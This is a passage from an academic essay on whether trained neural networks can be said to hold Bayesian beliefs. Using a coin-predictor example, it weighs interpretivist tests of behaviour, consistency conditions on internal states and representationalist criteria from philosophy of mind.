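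To motivate the method, Aswadi and colleagues argue that different priors and posteriors can produce identical predictions. This seems to contradict de Finetti's theorem. Their example is a regression problem with two coefficients and one observation. Two priors lead to posteriors with the same mean, so they give the same best guess about a new output, but one predicts a single cluster of likely values around that guess and the other predicts two clusters. Comparing only best guesses, as earlier studies of regression did, would miss the difference.

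Likewise, an output of 3/5 for a coin reveals only the mean of the posterior, but the prediction after one further head lets us calculate the variance. If that prediction is 2/3, the posterior average of θ² must be 3/5 × 2/3 = 2/5, so the variance is 2/5 − 9/25 = 1/25 and the standard deviation is 0.2, as for Beta(3,2). Falck, Wang and Holmes (2024) similarly argue in *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?* that one cannot identify the posterior from single-step predictions but can from whole simulated sequences. Different posteriors can therefore share any limited set of predictions, but not the complete set.

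Predictive Monte Carlo uses only outputs, so it recovers the posterior that an interpretivist should attribute. A stored table with an entry for every history would give the same results as a network that computes its answers. The method's validity also depends on conditions that Aswadi and colleagues did not verify. In linear regression, when the starting sequence came from an unfamiliar task, the recovered posterior matched neither of the two they had calculated for comparison. They could not tell whether the network had departed from both or its predictions were too far from exchangeable for the method to be valid. They also do not know whether the method would work on large language models.

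### Networks that are only roughly exchangeable

A trained network is unlikely to treat every ordering of the same coin flips exactly alike. If it outputs 0.60 after heads-heads-tails and 0.62 after tails-heads-heads, no prior over a constant bias reproduces both numbers. The interpreter must then decide whether a prior that almost fits is good enough.

Falck and colleagues test for such failures with the *martingale property*, which every exchangeable predictor has. A predictor's current prediction should equal the average of its possible next predictions, weighted by how likely it thinks each outcome is. After heads, tails, heads, the ideal coin predictor gives heads a probability of 3/5. A fourth toss would move this to 2/3 if it landed heads or 1/2 if it landed tails, and the weighted average is 3/5 × 2/3 + 2/5 × 1/2 = 3/5. If a network's predictions drift on average as it reads its own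 simulated data, it is in effect treating its own output as new evidence.

Falck and colleagues gave 50 coin tosses to language models of the time, including GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Llama 2 and Mistral, and had them continue the sequence. For the first 25 further tosses, most of the models stayed within the range expected of a Bayesian reasoner, with GPT-4 the main exception. When the continuation was 100 tosses long, more of them fell outside that range. On data from a normal distribution, every model except GPT-3.5 clearly failed. Falck and colleagues concluded that learning from examples in the prompt is not Bayesian. But these models were trained on general text, not on coins drawn from a known distribution, so the result is little evidence about meta-learned agents. It also rules out only Bayesian reasoning that assumes a constant source. A model could still be reasoning from a prior over whole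 sequences in which the coin changes as it is tossed.

Chlon, Khamis and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs are Bayesian in Expectation, Not Realization*, accept that language models are sensitive to the order of the data and examine how much this worsens their predictions. They prove that the expected excess loss from reading the data in one arbitrary order equals the excess loss of the prediction averaged over all orders plus the additional loss from relying on a single order, which is never negative. With 256 binary observations in the prompt, the loss of Qwen2.5-7B's predictions was 0.020 bits higher than that of the Bayesian ones, and the loss of the 14B version's was 0.011 bits higher, after a small adjustment to prevent extreme probabilities. The predictions were also closer to the Bayesian formula than to the observed frequency, especially when there were few examples.

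On the interpretivist standard, such a small loss in score is a good reason to describe the model's predictions as approximately Bayesian, but a weaker reason to attribute a particular posterior to it. The smaller model's probabilities differed from the Bayesian ones by roughly 0.04, while the exact posterior after 256 tosses has a standard deviation of at most about 0.03. An error that hardly affects the score can therefore be larger than the standard deviation of the posterior the interpreter is trying to identify.

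Statisticians have looked for conditions weaker than exchangeability under which a posterior still exists. What they need is for the predictions to settle down along each long rollout, since the value at which they settle can then play the part of the coin's bias. Fortini, Petrone and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty Decomposition for Bayes-Filtered Transformers via Bayesian Predictive Inference*, arrange these conditions in order of strength and add a weaker one, which allows the predictions to drift as long as drifts in opposite directions cancel out. Under this condition they can estimate the posterior without any rollouts. If Δ_k is the change in the network's prediction at the kth toss, the variance of the posterior after n tosses is approximately

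(1/n²) × Σ k²Δ_k²

This works for an exact Bayesian predictor because its kth change is the difference between the outcome and the prediction, divided by k+2. Multiplying by k roughly cancels that division, so the sum measures how unpredictable the tosses are, and dividing by n² gives a variance that shrinks as evidence accumulates. For a small transformer trained on coin tosses, the estimate after 200 tosses closely matched the correct posterior, and the network's behaviour was consistent with the new condition. Earlier tests of TabPFN, a much larger transformer that predicts entries in tables of data, had found violations of two of the stronger conditions and were inconclusive about a third.

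### Belief and goal in agents that act

*Is In-Context Reinforcement Learning A Posterior Sampler?* (Chen, Du and colleagues, 2026) applied these tests to transformers that play slot machines. In theory, transformers trained in this way should learn Thompson sampling, which means drawing one hypothesis from the posterior and pulling the arm that would be best if it were true. Two records of play with the same sufficient statistic should then lead to the same probabilities of choosing each arm. The probabilities differed, even where the network's results closely matched those of Thompson sampling and even when Chen and colleagues forced it to ignore the order of the record. The network also violated the martingale property.

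Their definition of a Bayesian agent is purely behavioural. An agent meets it if some prior, combined with some fixed rule for choosing an action under each hypothesis, reproduces the agent's choices. The interpreter of such an agent would have two unknowns, the prior and the rule, because a change in the attributed prior can make up for a change in the rule.

A bet shows how different combinations of probabilities and values can lead to the same choice. An agent may take one of two tickets, one that wins if the next coin toss lands heads and one that wins if it lands tails. Suppose the agent gives heads a probability of 2/3 and values each prize at 1. The heads ticket is then worth 2/3 to it and the tails ticket 1/3. Suppose instead that the agent gives heads a probability of 1/2, and values the heads prize at 2 and the tails prize at 1. The tickets are then worth 1 and 1/2. In both cases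 the heads ticket is worth twice as much as the tails ticket, so the agent takes it.

If the bookmaker had doubled the prize, the interpreter could make the prizes equal and see whether the preference disappeared. But if the agent cares twice as much about a pound won on heads as about a pound won on tails, changing the prizes does not help. Expected value multiplies the probability of each state by the value of the outcome in that state, so doubling one and halving the other leaves the product unchanged, whatever the prizes are. Similarly, an agent in the Tiger problem that listens for longer than expected may put little trust in the sounds or may greatly fear the tiger.

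Predictors seemed to escape this problem because the interpreter assumed that their goal was to minimise ordinary log loss. Suppose instead that the loss was doubled whenever the coin landed heads. A network that believed heads had probability p would then do best by outputting 2p/(1+p), so an output of 3/5 would indicate a belief of 3/7.

Applied to the coin predictor's first two outputs, this reinterpretation attributes to it a probability of heads of 1/3 before any tosses, 1/2 after a head and 1/5 after a tail. The average of the two later probabilities, weighted by the initial probabilities of a head and a tail, is 1/3 × 1/2 + 2/3 × 1/5 = 3/10, not 1/3. These beliefs are consistent only for someone who thinks the coin is less likely to land heads on the second toss than on the first. An interpreter can therefore use changes in belief over time to choose between some pairs of belief and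 goal, but only with assumptions about which beliefs are plausible.

### Every deterministic policy is optimal for something

McGregor and colleagues consider an interpreter who makes no such assumptions. In their framework, a policy is a complete description of how a system would respond to any sequence of inputs. The interpreter attributes a belief and a goal to it. The belief is a model of the world that also produces a hidden success signal, and the goal is to maximise the probability that success occurs at least once. They call this combination a *teleo-environment*. An attribution is permissible if the policy is optimal for it, even if the real world is nothing like the attributed one.

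*Formalising the intentional stance 2* (McGregor, timorl and Virgo, 2025) proves that every deterministic policy, one that always responds to the same history in the same way, is the only optimal policy for some teleo-environment. The proof constructs such an environment. At each step the world produces a random input, and success occurs with probability 3/4 as long as the system has done exactly what the policy prescribes. After any other action, success becomes impossible. A system that follows the policy eventually succeeds with probability 1. If its first action is wrong, it has a 1/4 chance of never succeeding, and departing from the policy at any later step also carries some risk of failure.

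We can treat each of the coin predictor's outputs, rounded to a fixed number of decimal places, as an action. The construction then attributes to the network the belief that heads and tails are equally likely on every toss, regardless of earlier tosses, and the goal of producing 1/2, 2/3, 1/2 and 3/5 when the coin lands heads, tails, heads. The outputs that seemed to be strong evidence of a uniform prior are therefore also uniquely optimal for an agent that has this goal and is certain the coin is fair.

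Conversely, only deterministic policies can be uniquely optimal. A policy that acts at random is a mixture of other policies, at least one of which must do as well as the mixture. McGregor and colleagues call their result a "no-go theorem" for telling agents from other systems by some special feature of their behaviour.

#### Updating that depends on the goal

McGregor and colleagues find that a permissible attribution of a teleo-environment remains permissible after the next observation if the interpreter updates it by Bayes' rule on the system's action, its input, and the assumption that success has not yet occurred. They call this procedure *value-laden filtering*. The assumption may be false, and the system has no access to the success signal.

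Suppose an agent's first step has a 0.9 probability of succeeding and leading to world X, and otherwise fails and leads to world Y. The agent cannot tell X from Y. Action A would bring a second success in X, while action B would bring a first success in Y. Since only the first success counts, the agent should choose B, although it is probably in X. Value-laden filtering describes the agent as certain that it is in Y. Alternatively, the interpreter can change the environment it attributes to the agent so that a second success is never available. Under ordinary Bayesian updating, the agent then gives X a probability of 0.9 but expects to gain nothing there. Both descriptions fit the same behaviour, but the agent's probability for X is 0 in the first and 0.9 in the second.

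When memory is limited, optimal behaviour need not be consistent with updating. In a puzzle from game theory, an absent-minded driver on a road with endless identical exits must turn off at the second but can't remember passing any. If the driver continues past each exit with probability c, the chance of success is c(1−c), which is greatest at c = 1/2. This random policy is uniquely optimal among drivers with no memory. Once the driver has passed the first exit, turning off for certain would be best, but the driver still does so only half the time. No value-laden update of the original attribution fits this behaviour. McGregor and colleagues also construct a deterministic example, in which a machine with a few memory states has to use one of them for its opening move and cannot perform perfectly afterwards. Optimal behaviour remains consistent with updating if the limits allow a system to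 follow one permitted policy up to any given point and another from then on. A fixed amount of memory can violate this condition.

### Representation theorems

Decision theorists have more encouraging results. In 1954 the statistician L. J. Savage considered an agent that ranks acts, where an act assigns an outcome to every possible state of the world. If the ranking satisfies certain axioms, it can be represented as a ranking by expected utility, with only one probability distribution and, apart from the choice of zero and unit, only one utility scale. The probability distribution looks like the unique belief that the interpretivist wants.

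The probabilities are unique partly because of what Savage assumes. He takes an outcome to have the same value in every state, which excludes an agent that values a pound won on heads twice as much as one won on tails. He also starts from a ranking of all acts, including ones no one could offer. The behaviour of a network trained on four slot-machine tasks gives far less than that. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern's earlier theorem takes the probabilities as given and derives only the utilities. In Ethan Bolker's later version, the agent ranks propositions, and more than one probability distribution can usually fit its ranking.

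McGregor and colleagues start from behaviour alone because, they argue, an observer cannot infer an agent's preferences from its choices without knowing its beliefs, or its beliefs without knowing its preferences. Their theorem, like Savage's, lets an observer derive a belief and a goal from a pattern of behaviour. In the classical theorems, fairly simple transformations relate the different representations of the same preferences, but the teleo-environments that fit one policy can be completely unlike each other.

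### How an interpretivist can choose between attributions

The attribution that makes every policy optimal has the same fault as the story about the lectern. The interpreter must already know everything the system will do in order to state it. For the coin predictor, the interpreter has to list the output for each history or include the Bayesian formula in the goal, and the belief that the coin is fair then adds nothing to the prediction. Attributing a uniform prior and the goal of low log loss predicts all the outputs and also suggests what the network would do if it had to bet on the next three tosses. Dennett's requirement of predictive gain therefore excludes the trivial attributions, and the theorem does not refute an interpretivist who insists on that requirement.

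Simplicity also helps to exclude the eleven-point prior and the coin that changes between tosses. It does little to separate a probability of 2/3 with equal values from a probability of 1/2 with double the value on heads, since each takes about the same number of words to state. An interpreter who follows Dennett's procedure would look at the system's surroundings and purpose. If the training reward was the same for heads and tails, the interpreter would naturally attribute equal values, and therefore a probability of 2/3. McGregor and colleagues deliberately leave the real environment out of their framework, so they can't use this evidence. If the surroundings also fit both attributions equally well, Dennett would accept either.

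McGregor and colleagues do not claim to have captured the whole of Dennett's view. Their framework determines which beliefs and goals are consistent with a policy but not which are natural or useful, and they describe the lack of any way to rank attributions as a crucial gap. The framework also cannot distinguish a belief that a jar holds seven biscuits from a belief that the square of the number of biscuits is 49, because both describe the same state of the world.

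They suspect the answer lies in bounded rationality, which would mean comparing a system only with others that have similar memory and computing power. An attribution that required the system to remember a million separate instructions would then be a poor one for a machine with 32 numbers in its memory. But the interpreter would first have to find out those limits, and an observer who sees only inputs and outputs can establish only the minimum memory a system needs to behave as it does, when it may have more.

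## When a machine's internal states can be consistently read as posteriors

An interpreter who can see inside a network can also attribute beliefs to its internal states rather than to its behaviour as a whole. *Interpreting Dynamical Systems as Bayesian Reasoners* (Virgo, Biehl and McGregor, 2021) sets out when this is possible. As on the interpretivist standard, the interpreter chooses which beliefs to attribute, but here they must assign a probability distribution to every internal state. When an input moves the machine to a new state, the distribution assigned to that state must be the one that Bayes' rule gives.

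### The consistency equation

A *machine*, in their definition, is a state machine without the output rule, so it has only states and a rule that gives the next state m′ for each current state m and input x. (Virgo and colleagues also allow this rule to be random.) The observer adds a *model* φ(x | θ), the probability of each input if the hidden quantity has the value θ, and an *interpretation map* ψ(θ | m), which assigns a distribution over θ to each state. The *consistency equation* connects them:

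ψ(θ | m) × φ(x | θ) = P(x | m) × ψ(θ | m′)

This equation must hold for every θ and for every state m′ that can follow m on input x. P(x | m) is the probability of x according to the attributed belief, Σ ψ(θ | m) φ(x | θ). Dividing both sides by P(x | m) gives Bayes' rule, with ψ(θ | m) as the prior and ψ(θ | m′) as the posterior. A more general version lets the hidden quantity change between inputs, as in a POMDP.

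If the attributed belief gives an input zero probability, both sides of the equation are zero and the next belief can be anything. Virgo and colleagues illustrate this with a three-state machine, which we can think of as watching a coin that has either two heads or two tails. It starts in a state the observer reads as undecided, and the first toss moves it to one the observer reads as certain. If a later toss contradicts that certainty, the machine may jump to any state at random and the equation still holds.

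The equation doesn't refer to the real source of the inputs, so the attributed beliefs can be consistent but wrong. If a machine's states fit the belief that a coin's bias is either 0.7 or 0.3, they still fit that belief when the coin's real bias is 0.6.

### A machine that counts and a machine that subtracts

The ideal coin predictor counts heads, h, and tails, t. Suppose the observer assigns Beta(h+1, t+1) to the state (h, t). After one head and one tail, the assigned density is 6θ(1−θ), which gives another head a probability of 1/2. If the third toss is heads, the left side of the equation is this density times θ, or 6θ²(1−θ). The machine moves to (2, 1), whose density is 12θ²(1−θ). The right side multiplies that density by the 1/2 probability of heads, which also gives 6θ²(1−θ). The two sides match in the same way for every state and either outcome, so the observer can read this machine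 as learning the bias of any coin.

The uniform prior is still the observer's choice. Assigning Beta(h+10, t+10) to the same states also satisfies the equation, because each head raises the first number by one. The counts alone don't show whether the machine began with no idea of the bias or with the belief that the coin was nearly fair.

Another of their machines stores only d, the number of heads minus the number of tails. Virgo and colleagues read it as deciding whether the coin's bias is 3/4 or 1/4. More generally, let the two possible biases be q and 1−q, with q above one half. As with the symbols A and B in the earlier example, each observation multiplies or divides the odds by a fixed factor, here q/(1−q). If the two biases are equally likely at the start, then

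log odds of q = d × ln(q/(1−q))

For q = 0.7 and d = 2, the log odds are 2 × 0.847 = 1.695, and the probability of q is 1/(1 + e^(−1.695)), or about 0.845. Given this belief, the next toss lands heads with probability 0.638. If it does, d rises to 3 and the probability of q rises to 0.927. The consistency equation holds for this step, since 0.845 × 0.7 and 0.638 × 0.927 are both about 0.591.

An observer can give the counting machine this reading too, by computing d = h − t from its counts and assigning the belief that goes with d. This works because the subtraction turns each state of the counting machine into a state of the difference machine, and the result is the same whether one subtracts before or after a toss. (A mapping from one machine's states to another's that preserves transitions and outputs is a *simulation*; these two machines have no outputs.)

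| Tosses | Counts (h, t) | Read as learning any bias | Read as deciding between 0.7 and 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heads | (1,0) | Beta(2,1); next head 0.667 | 0.7 on a bias of 0.7; next head 0.58 |
| Heads, heads | (2,0) | Beta(3,1); next head 0.75 | 0.845 on a bias of 0.7; next head 0.638 |
| Heads, tails, heads | (2,1) | Beta(3,2); next head 0.6 | 0.7 on a bias of 0.7; next head 0.58 |

Both readings of the same machine obey Bayes' rule at every step. Virgo and colleagues conclude that one cannot choose between consistent readings by examining internal dynamics alone.

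The difference machine allows fewer readings. A head followed by a tail returns it to its earlier state, so the attributed belief must also return to its earlier value. Over those two tosses, Bayes' rule multiplies the probability of each bias θ by θ(1−θ) and rescales, which leaves the belief unchanged only if θ(1−θ) is equal for every bias the belief allows. At most two biases can satisfy this, and if there are two, they must add up to 1. Therefore no observer can consistently read this machine as having a uniform prior, so the dynamics exclude some beliefs even though they don't single one out.

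### Machines with only trivial readings

Every machine has a trivial reading, in which all its states are assigned the same belief and the inputs provide no evidence about anything hidden. Virgo and colleagues prove that this is the only reading for any machine with discrete states in which every input can lead from any state to any other. After an input that is possible under the attributed belief, Bayes' rule allows only one posterior, but the machine could be in any of its states, so they must all be assigned that posterior.

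The transition probabilities make no difference as long as they are above zero. Suppose that at each toss a counter had a one-in-a-billion chance of jumping to some other pair of counts, with every pair possible. It would almost always behave like a perfect counter, but it would have only trivial readings.

Finite memory also limits exact readings. If a deterministic machine with finitely many states receives one head after another, it must eventually return to an earlier state, k heads after it was last there. Its belief must then be the same as before. This requires θ^k to be equal for every bias θ still possible under that belief, so only one bias can remain. But a run of heads can rule out only a bias of 0, so the initial belief can have included at most one other bias. A run of tails gives the same result with 1 in place of 0. The machine can therefore learn a fixed bias, on an exact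 reading, only if the candidates are 0 and 1, as in the three-state example.

The counting and difference machines avoid this because they have infinitely many states. A network on a digital computer has finitely many, so it can be read exactly as learning a coin's bias only up to some number of tosses. Virgo and colleagues leave approximate updating to future work, so anyone who applies their definition to a trained network has to decide how large an error to accept, just as they would when judging the network's outputs.

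### Adding outputs and goals

The readings so far leave out what the machine does. Virgo (2023), in *Unifilar Machines and the Adjoint Structure of Bayesian Filtering*, describes an ideal machine whose states are the posteriors. Another machine implements the same reasoning if some map from its states to the ideal machine's states preserves transitions and predictions. Virgo's main practical example is the Kalman filter, a standard method for tracking a hidden quantity from noisy measurements. Its posterior is always a normal distribution, so it only has to store and update the numbers that specify that distribution.

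*Interpreting systems as solving POMDPs* (Biehl and Virgo, 2022) extends the definition to actions. The observer attributes a complete POMDP to the machine, including a reward, and the machine's output in each state must be the best action for the belief assigned to that state. Biehl and Virgo assume that the observer already knows the machine's dynamics, and they check whether the attributed beliefs and goals are consistent with those dynamics, whereas Dennett's test was whether attributing beliefs improves prediction.

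Detailed outputs exclude many readings. If the counting machine outputs 3/5 after heads, tails, heads, and the observer assumes its goal is to minimize ordinary log loss, then Beta(h+10, t+10) no longer fits, because the best output would be 12/23. The choice between 0.7 and 0.3 doesn't fit either, because the best output would be 0.58. Coarser outputs exclude fewer readings. A machine that calls heads whenever it has counted more heads than tails, and tails otherwise, makes the best possible call on all three readings.

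### The good regulator theorem

Another line of work derives beliefs from success at a task. In 1970 the cyberneticians Conant and Ashby argued that anything that regulates a system well must be a model of that system, but their theorem proves less than that. The essay *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem* calls their paper's title and summary perhaps the most misleading its author has seen in mathematics. *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents* (Virgo, Biehl and colleagues, 2025) notes that the 1970 theorem covers only regulators that are not unnecessarily complex, and proves a different theorem that covers all regulators.

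In this model, time passes in discrete steps, and the agent and its environment are both deterministic. A belief is a set of possibilities without probabilities. The observer chooses a *good set*, which contains the combinations of agent state and environment state that count as success. The agent is a *good regulator* if the good set contains at least one non-empty *regulating set*, a set of combinations that the agent and environment never leave once they are in it.

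A thermostat has two states, heater on and heater off. At each step, the room warms by one degree if the heater is on and cools by one degree if it is off. The thermostat then measures the temperature and turns the heater on at 20 degrees or below and off at 21 or above. It succeeds if it keeps the room between 19 and 22 degrees. The largest regulating set pairs "heater on" with 19, 20 and 21 degrees, and "heater off" with 20, 21 and 22.

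The theorem maps these combinations to beliefs. When the heater is on, the observer reads the thermostat as believing that the room is at 19, 20 or 21 degrees. The room must then move to 20, 21 or 22. If the measurement is 22, the heater goes off, and the observer attributes the belief that the room is at 20, 21 or 22. This belief is less precise than the measurement would justify, but the definition allows an agent to forget information as long as it doesn't rule out a possibility that the evidence leaves open.

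Virgo and colleagues prove that an agent is a good regulator exactly when the beliefs obtained in this way update consistently, at least one state has a belief that can be satisfied, and every belief implies that the goal is currently met. The proof is short because the two descriptions match part by part. For example, if the agent and environment never leave the regulating set, no update can exclude the environment's actual state.

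The result gives the observer considerable freedom in choosing the regulating set and the environment. The thermostat has a smaller regulating set, in which the heater is on at exactly 20 degrees and off at exactly 21. An observer who uses that set will read the same thermostat as always certain of the temperature. The environment need not be the real one. If the thermostat would also succeed in a greenhouse, the observer can attribute beliefs about a greenhouse to it.

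Some of the resulting models are trivial. A doorstop, which succeeds by staying where it is, has only one state. Under the theorem, that state counts as an unchanging belief that the door is in one of the positions from which it will remain open. A detective who gathers clues and eliminates suspects also satisfies the theorem, but the beliefs attributed to the detective change with the evidence. *A Bayesian Interpretation of the Internal Model Principle* (Baltieri, Biehl and colleagues, 2025) describes a case in between. Under the assumptions of that principle, a result in control theory, a controller that has reached its target runs without feedback. An observer can read the controller's states as beliefs that follow a changing environment, but the controller's observations never affect them.

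Virgo and colleagues therefore treat the model as part of the observer's description. The observer has to choose which part of the world is the agent, what counts as success and which regulating set to use, and none of these choices seems to be a property of the system itself. They add, citing Dennett, that the patterns that make a reading possible are real properties of the system's dynamics.

The theorem does not cover the coin predictor, because the predictor needs only a good average score on random tosses, whereas a good regulator must never leave the good set. Virgo and colleagues also say it is not obvious how to extend their result to random systems. The theorem therefore gives no reason to expect that a network with nearly the lowest possible log loss has the posterior in its internal states.

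### Consistency and function

Two machines can behave identically even when only one of them can be consistently read as having a particular prior. Suppose one machine stores the counts of heads and tails, another stores only the difference between them, and each predicts heads when it has seen more heads than tails. They make the same prediction after every history, but an observer can consistently read only the first as having a uniform prior. Whether a reading is consistent is an empirical matter, since it depends on transitions that a researcher can measure.

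McGregor and colleagues describe the conditions for a consistent reading as relatively weak, and for some machines these conditions impose no constraint. If a machine stores the complete list of tosses, every history leads to a different state. An observer can then choose any prior and any model, calculate the posterior for each history, and assign it to the corresponding state. The result always satisfies the equation, even though the observer has done all the inference.

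A representationalist would want a reason to think that carrying a particular posterior is the state's function. Virgo and colleagues acknowledged in 2021 that the wider context might favour one reading, for instance if a designer intended it or evolution selected for it. For a trained network, the training distribution is the obvious place to look. Training on coins with uniformly distributed biases would favour reading the counts as Beta(h+1, t+1), while training on coins with biases of only 0.7 and 0.3 would favour the other reading.

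*A continuity of Markov blanket interpretations under the Free Energy Principle* (2022) distinguishes having a model from merely being one. An outside observer can describe the Watt governor, which mechanically keeps a steam engine at a steady speed, as performing inference, but this is only the observer's description. The claim that a system has a model needs more support, such as predictions that people would not have made without that claim. Virgo and colleagues concede that their 2025 theorem may be about being a model in this sense, because the observer supplies the interpretation.

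The definitions also do not require the state to affect the output. For example, a machine could produce the correct coin predictions from a lookup table and also contain two counters that no other part of it reads, so that removing the counters would not change any prediction. An observer can still assign the right posterior to the counters after every toss, and the table's outputs will be optimal for that posterior, so the machine satisfies both the consistency equation and Biehl and Virgo's condition on outputs.

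## The representational standard, on which belief requires states that carry and use the posterior

On the representational standard, the unused counters beside the lookup table are not beliefs, because they do nothing to produce the machine's predictions. In everyday explanations, someone's belief that the stove is on results from seeing the dial and leads them to turn the stove off. The belief is one of the causes in such explanations, so something inside the person must do the causing.

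Representationalism is probably the majority view among philosophers of mind, according to an estimate by Eric Schwitzgebel that Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini quote. They call the interpretivist alternative "representationally lightweight" because it requires no particular internal structure. Representationalists disagree about what makes an internal state a representation, so they set different requirements for a network.

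### What makes a state a representation

Thoughts can differ in content, as thinking that Marvin is melancholy differs from thinking that Sam is, and in attitude, as believing that Marvin is melancholy differs from hoping or doubting it. Fodor (1980), in *Methodological Solipsism Considered as a Research Strategy in Cognitive Psychology*, explains both differences by treating a thought as a relation between a person and an internal representation. The representation supplies the content, and the relation makes the thought a belief rather than a hope. Fodor adds that mental processes respond only to the form of representations, roughly their shape, and not to their meaning or truth. His example is Terry Winograd's program, which moved simulated toy blocks and produced sentences about them. Because the blocks did not exist, all the program's beliefs were false, but this made no difference to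 how it ran.

If processes respond only to form, two beliefs with different contents need representations that differ in form. The coin predictor's state after heads, tails, heads must therefore differ from its state after tails, heads, tails in some way that can affect later computation. Whether a representation is a belief also depends on the agent's relation to it. An agent that plans ahead might work out the posterior it would have if the next toss landed heads. A state that carried Beta(4,2) for this purpose would be a supposition, and it would be a belief only if the agent used it as its current estimate.

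Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini quote three conditions that Fodor had set for beliefs and desires by 1987. The states must be open to evaluation as true or false, they must have causal powers, and the generalisations of commonsense psychology must be largely true of them. One is that people tend to do what they believe will get them what they want. The coin predictor does so little that the third condition hardly applies to it. An agent that chooses between slot machines comes closer to meeting it, because its choices depend on its estimates and on what it gains from a payout.

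Fred Dretske used information and learning to answer the further question of how a physical state comes to be about anything. In the philosopher Stich's summary, an animal has an internal state that indicates some condition, and conditioning links that state to a movement because of what it indicates. Indicating the condition then becomes the state's function, so the state represents that condition. Since the state also shapes behaviour, it is a belief, or at least a "proto-belief".

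Training can do something similar to a network. Suppose that before training, one unit becomes more active each time the coin lands heads. The unit will tend to be more active for coins that favour heads, so training strengthens its connection to the output. On Dretske's account, the unit thereby acquires the function of indicating the coin's bias. Another unit with the same activity but no connection to the output would carry the same information but represent nothing. The network's history also matters, because a network that got identical weights by accident would not have acquired the function through learning.

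The philosopher William Ramsey thinks Dretske's conditions are too weak. *Demands on a representational theory* (Ramsey 2007) sets a "job description challenge": anyone who calls a state a representation must explain what it does that makes it one. If a biologist calls a structure a pump but can say only that it absorbs a chemical, the description fits a sponge better. Similarly, a compass needle carries information about magnetic north because it depends on where north is, but the needle serves as a representation because a traveller consults it. Nobody inside a network consults its states, so something else must make a state's content relevant to what the state does.

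Ramsey's main target is what he calls the "receptor notion", on which a state represents whatever regularly and reliably causes it. Akagi notes in *Representation Re-construed* that Ramsey thinks this notion lies behind claims about representations in the frog's visual cells and even in Venus flytraps. According to Sprevak's review of Ramsey's book, Ramsey proposes redescribing such states as causal relays or dispositions. Ramsey does accept representations that work like maps. Morgan (2013), in *Representations gone mental*, describes these "structural representations" as states that are said to function as internal models of something outside the system. Ramsey finds useful notions of representation mainly in classical theories, which treat thinking as the manipulation of symbols, and much less often in theories based on neural networks.

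On this view, a unit that switches on after heads and raises the next prediction only passes a signal along. A pair of counters would have a better claim to being a representation if the network could also run them forward, for example to work out what it would predict after three more heads, because it would then be using them as a stand-in for the coin.

#### Shea on relations that a system exploits

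Shea (2018), in *Representation in Cognitive Science*, combines the idea of function with a stricter account of use. He starts with a weak notion of information, on which one thing's being in state F carries information about another's being in state G if

P(G | F) ≠ P(G)

The counts (2,1) meet this condition because, under the uniform prior, they raise the probability that the coin favours heads from 1/2 to 11/16. But a state carries this kind of information about many things, so Shea needs a way to select the one it represents.

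Shea asks which correlations explain the system's success. He imagines a device that travels along a workbench to a power source. One component tracks the device's position, another tracks the position of the source, a third computes the difference between them, and a fourth sets the speed based on that difference. If light falls on the bench from one side, the first component also correlates with brightness. Brightness helps explain how the device reaches the source only because it correlates with position, whereas position explains this directly. For Shea, a component represents what it carries "unmediated explanatory information" about, so the first component represents position.

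He treats similarities of structure in the same way. Vervet monkeys have different alarm calls for eagles, leopards and snakes. An observer can order the calls to match how far above the ground each predator is usually found, but the monkeys do not use that order, so it represents nothing. In rats, brain cells that respond to neighbouring places activate one another, and the rat uses these links to find short routes. So if a network's states form a pattern that matches the possible posteriors, the pattern represents them only if later computation is sensitive to it.

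Shea's account requires an outcome that evolution, learning or the system's own survival has stabilised, and that the system can produce in varied circumstances. Accurate prediction after many different sequences of tosses seems to qualify. But Shea sets aside beliefs, desires and conscious states, saying that simpler representations are hard enough to explain. A network could therefore satisfy his account and still lack something that belief requires.

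### Four conditions that a researcher can test

Together, these accounts suggest four conditions that a researcher can check in a network. The state must vary with the posterior, change as Bayes' rule requires, affect the output because of the information it carries, and be capable of being wrong.

A state varies with the posterior if histories that lead to different posteriors always leave the network in different states. The machine that counts heads and tails passes this test. The machine that stores only the difference between them fails when the prior is uniform, because one head and the sequence heads, tails, heads lead to different posteriors but leave it in the same state. Passing this test alone means little, since a machine that stores the complete list of tosses also passes.

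To test updating, a researcher must first decide which posterior each state carries, and the natural guide is how the network uses the state to produce its output. Consider a forgetful counter that multiplies both its counts by 0.9 before it adds each new toss. To predict the next toss, it adds one to each count and uses heads' share of the total as the probability of heads, so a researcher would ordinarily read its states as Beta distributions. After one head and then one tail, its counts are 0.9 and 1, which gives Beta(1.9, 2). If the next toss is heads, Bayes' rule requires Beta(2.9, 2), but the forgetful counter moves to Beta(2.81, 1.9), so it fails the test that the perfect counter passes. Its counts never add up to more than 10, so it remains uncertain however many tosses it receives, which might suit a coin whose bias slowly changes but not one whose bias is fixed.

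The forgetful counter still passes the test of variation, because no two histories leave it in the same state. But as with the complete list of tosses, an observer could assign the correct posterior to each state by hand, so what a state represents has to depend on how the machine itself uses it. Transformers raise another difficulty, because they can recompute the state at each position from the whole sequence. Successive states may then agree with Bayes' rule even though none results from the one before. A representationalist has to decide whether this is updating or only computing the right answer afresh each time.

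The requirement of use excludes the counters beside the lookup table, but the ordinary counting predictor meets it because its output depends on its counts. The machine with the table would still fail if it added its two counters together and stopped when the total reached twenty tosses. Changing a counter would then change when the machine stops, but not its predictions, which would still come from the table. To show that a network uses a state as a posterior, experimenters must therefore alter the state and find that the output changes in the way a different posterior would require.

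Ramsey points out that the ordinary idea of representation includes the possibility of error. Suppose a fault adds an extra head to the trained counting predictor after heads, tails, heads, so that its state is (3,1) instead of (2,1) and its output is 2/3 instead of 3/5. The state is wrong because training gave it the function of tracking the evidence. Now suppose an untrained network had the same counters, unconnected to its output. A fault could still change (2,1) to (3,1), but the new state would not be an error, because nothing would make (2,1) the correct value.

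This kind of error differs from bad luck. If a coin with a bias of 0.2 lands heads, tails, heads, the correct posterior has a mean of 0.6, far from the truth. The predictor has an inaccurate belief about the coin, but it has made no mistake with its evidence.

### Herrmann and Levinstein's criteria

Daniel Herrmann and Benjamin Levinstein developed a similar list of four criteria for language models in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*. They look for an internal state that marks a sentence as true or false, or as more or less probable, and that the model uses to produce its output. Researchers usually search for such states with probes, separate models trained to recover information from a network's activations. The table lists the criteria alongside their closest equivalents for the coin predictor.

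| Criterion | Language model | Coin predictor |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | A probe recovers true answers to settled questions | A probe recovers the posterior that the tosses support |
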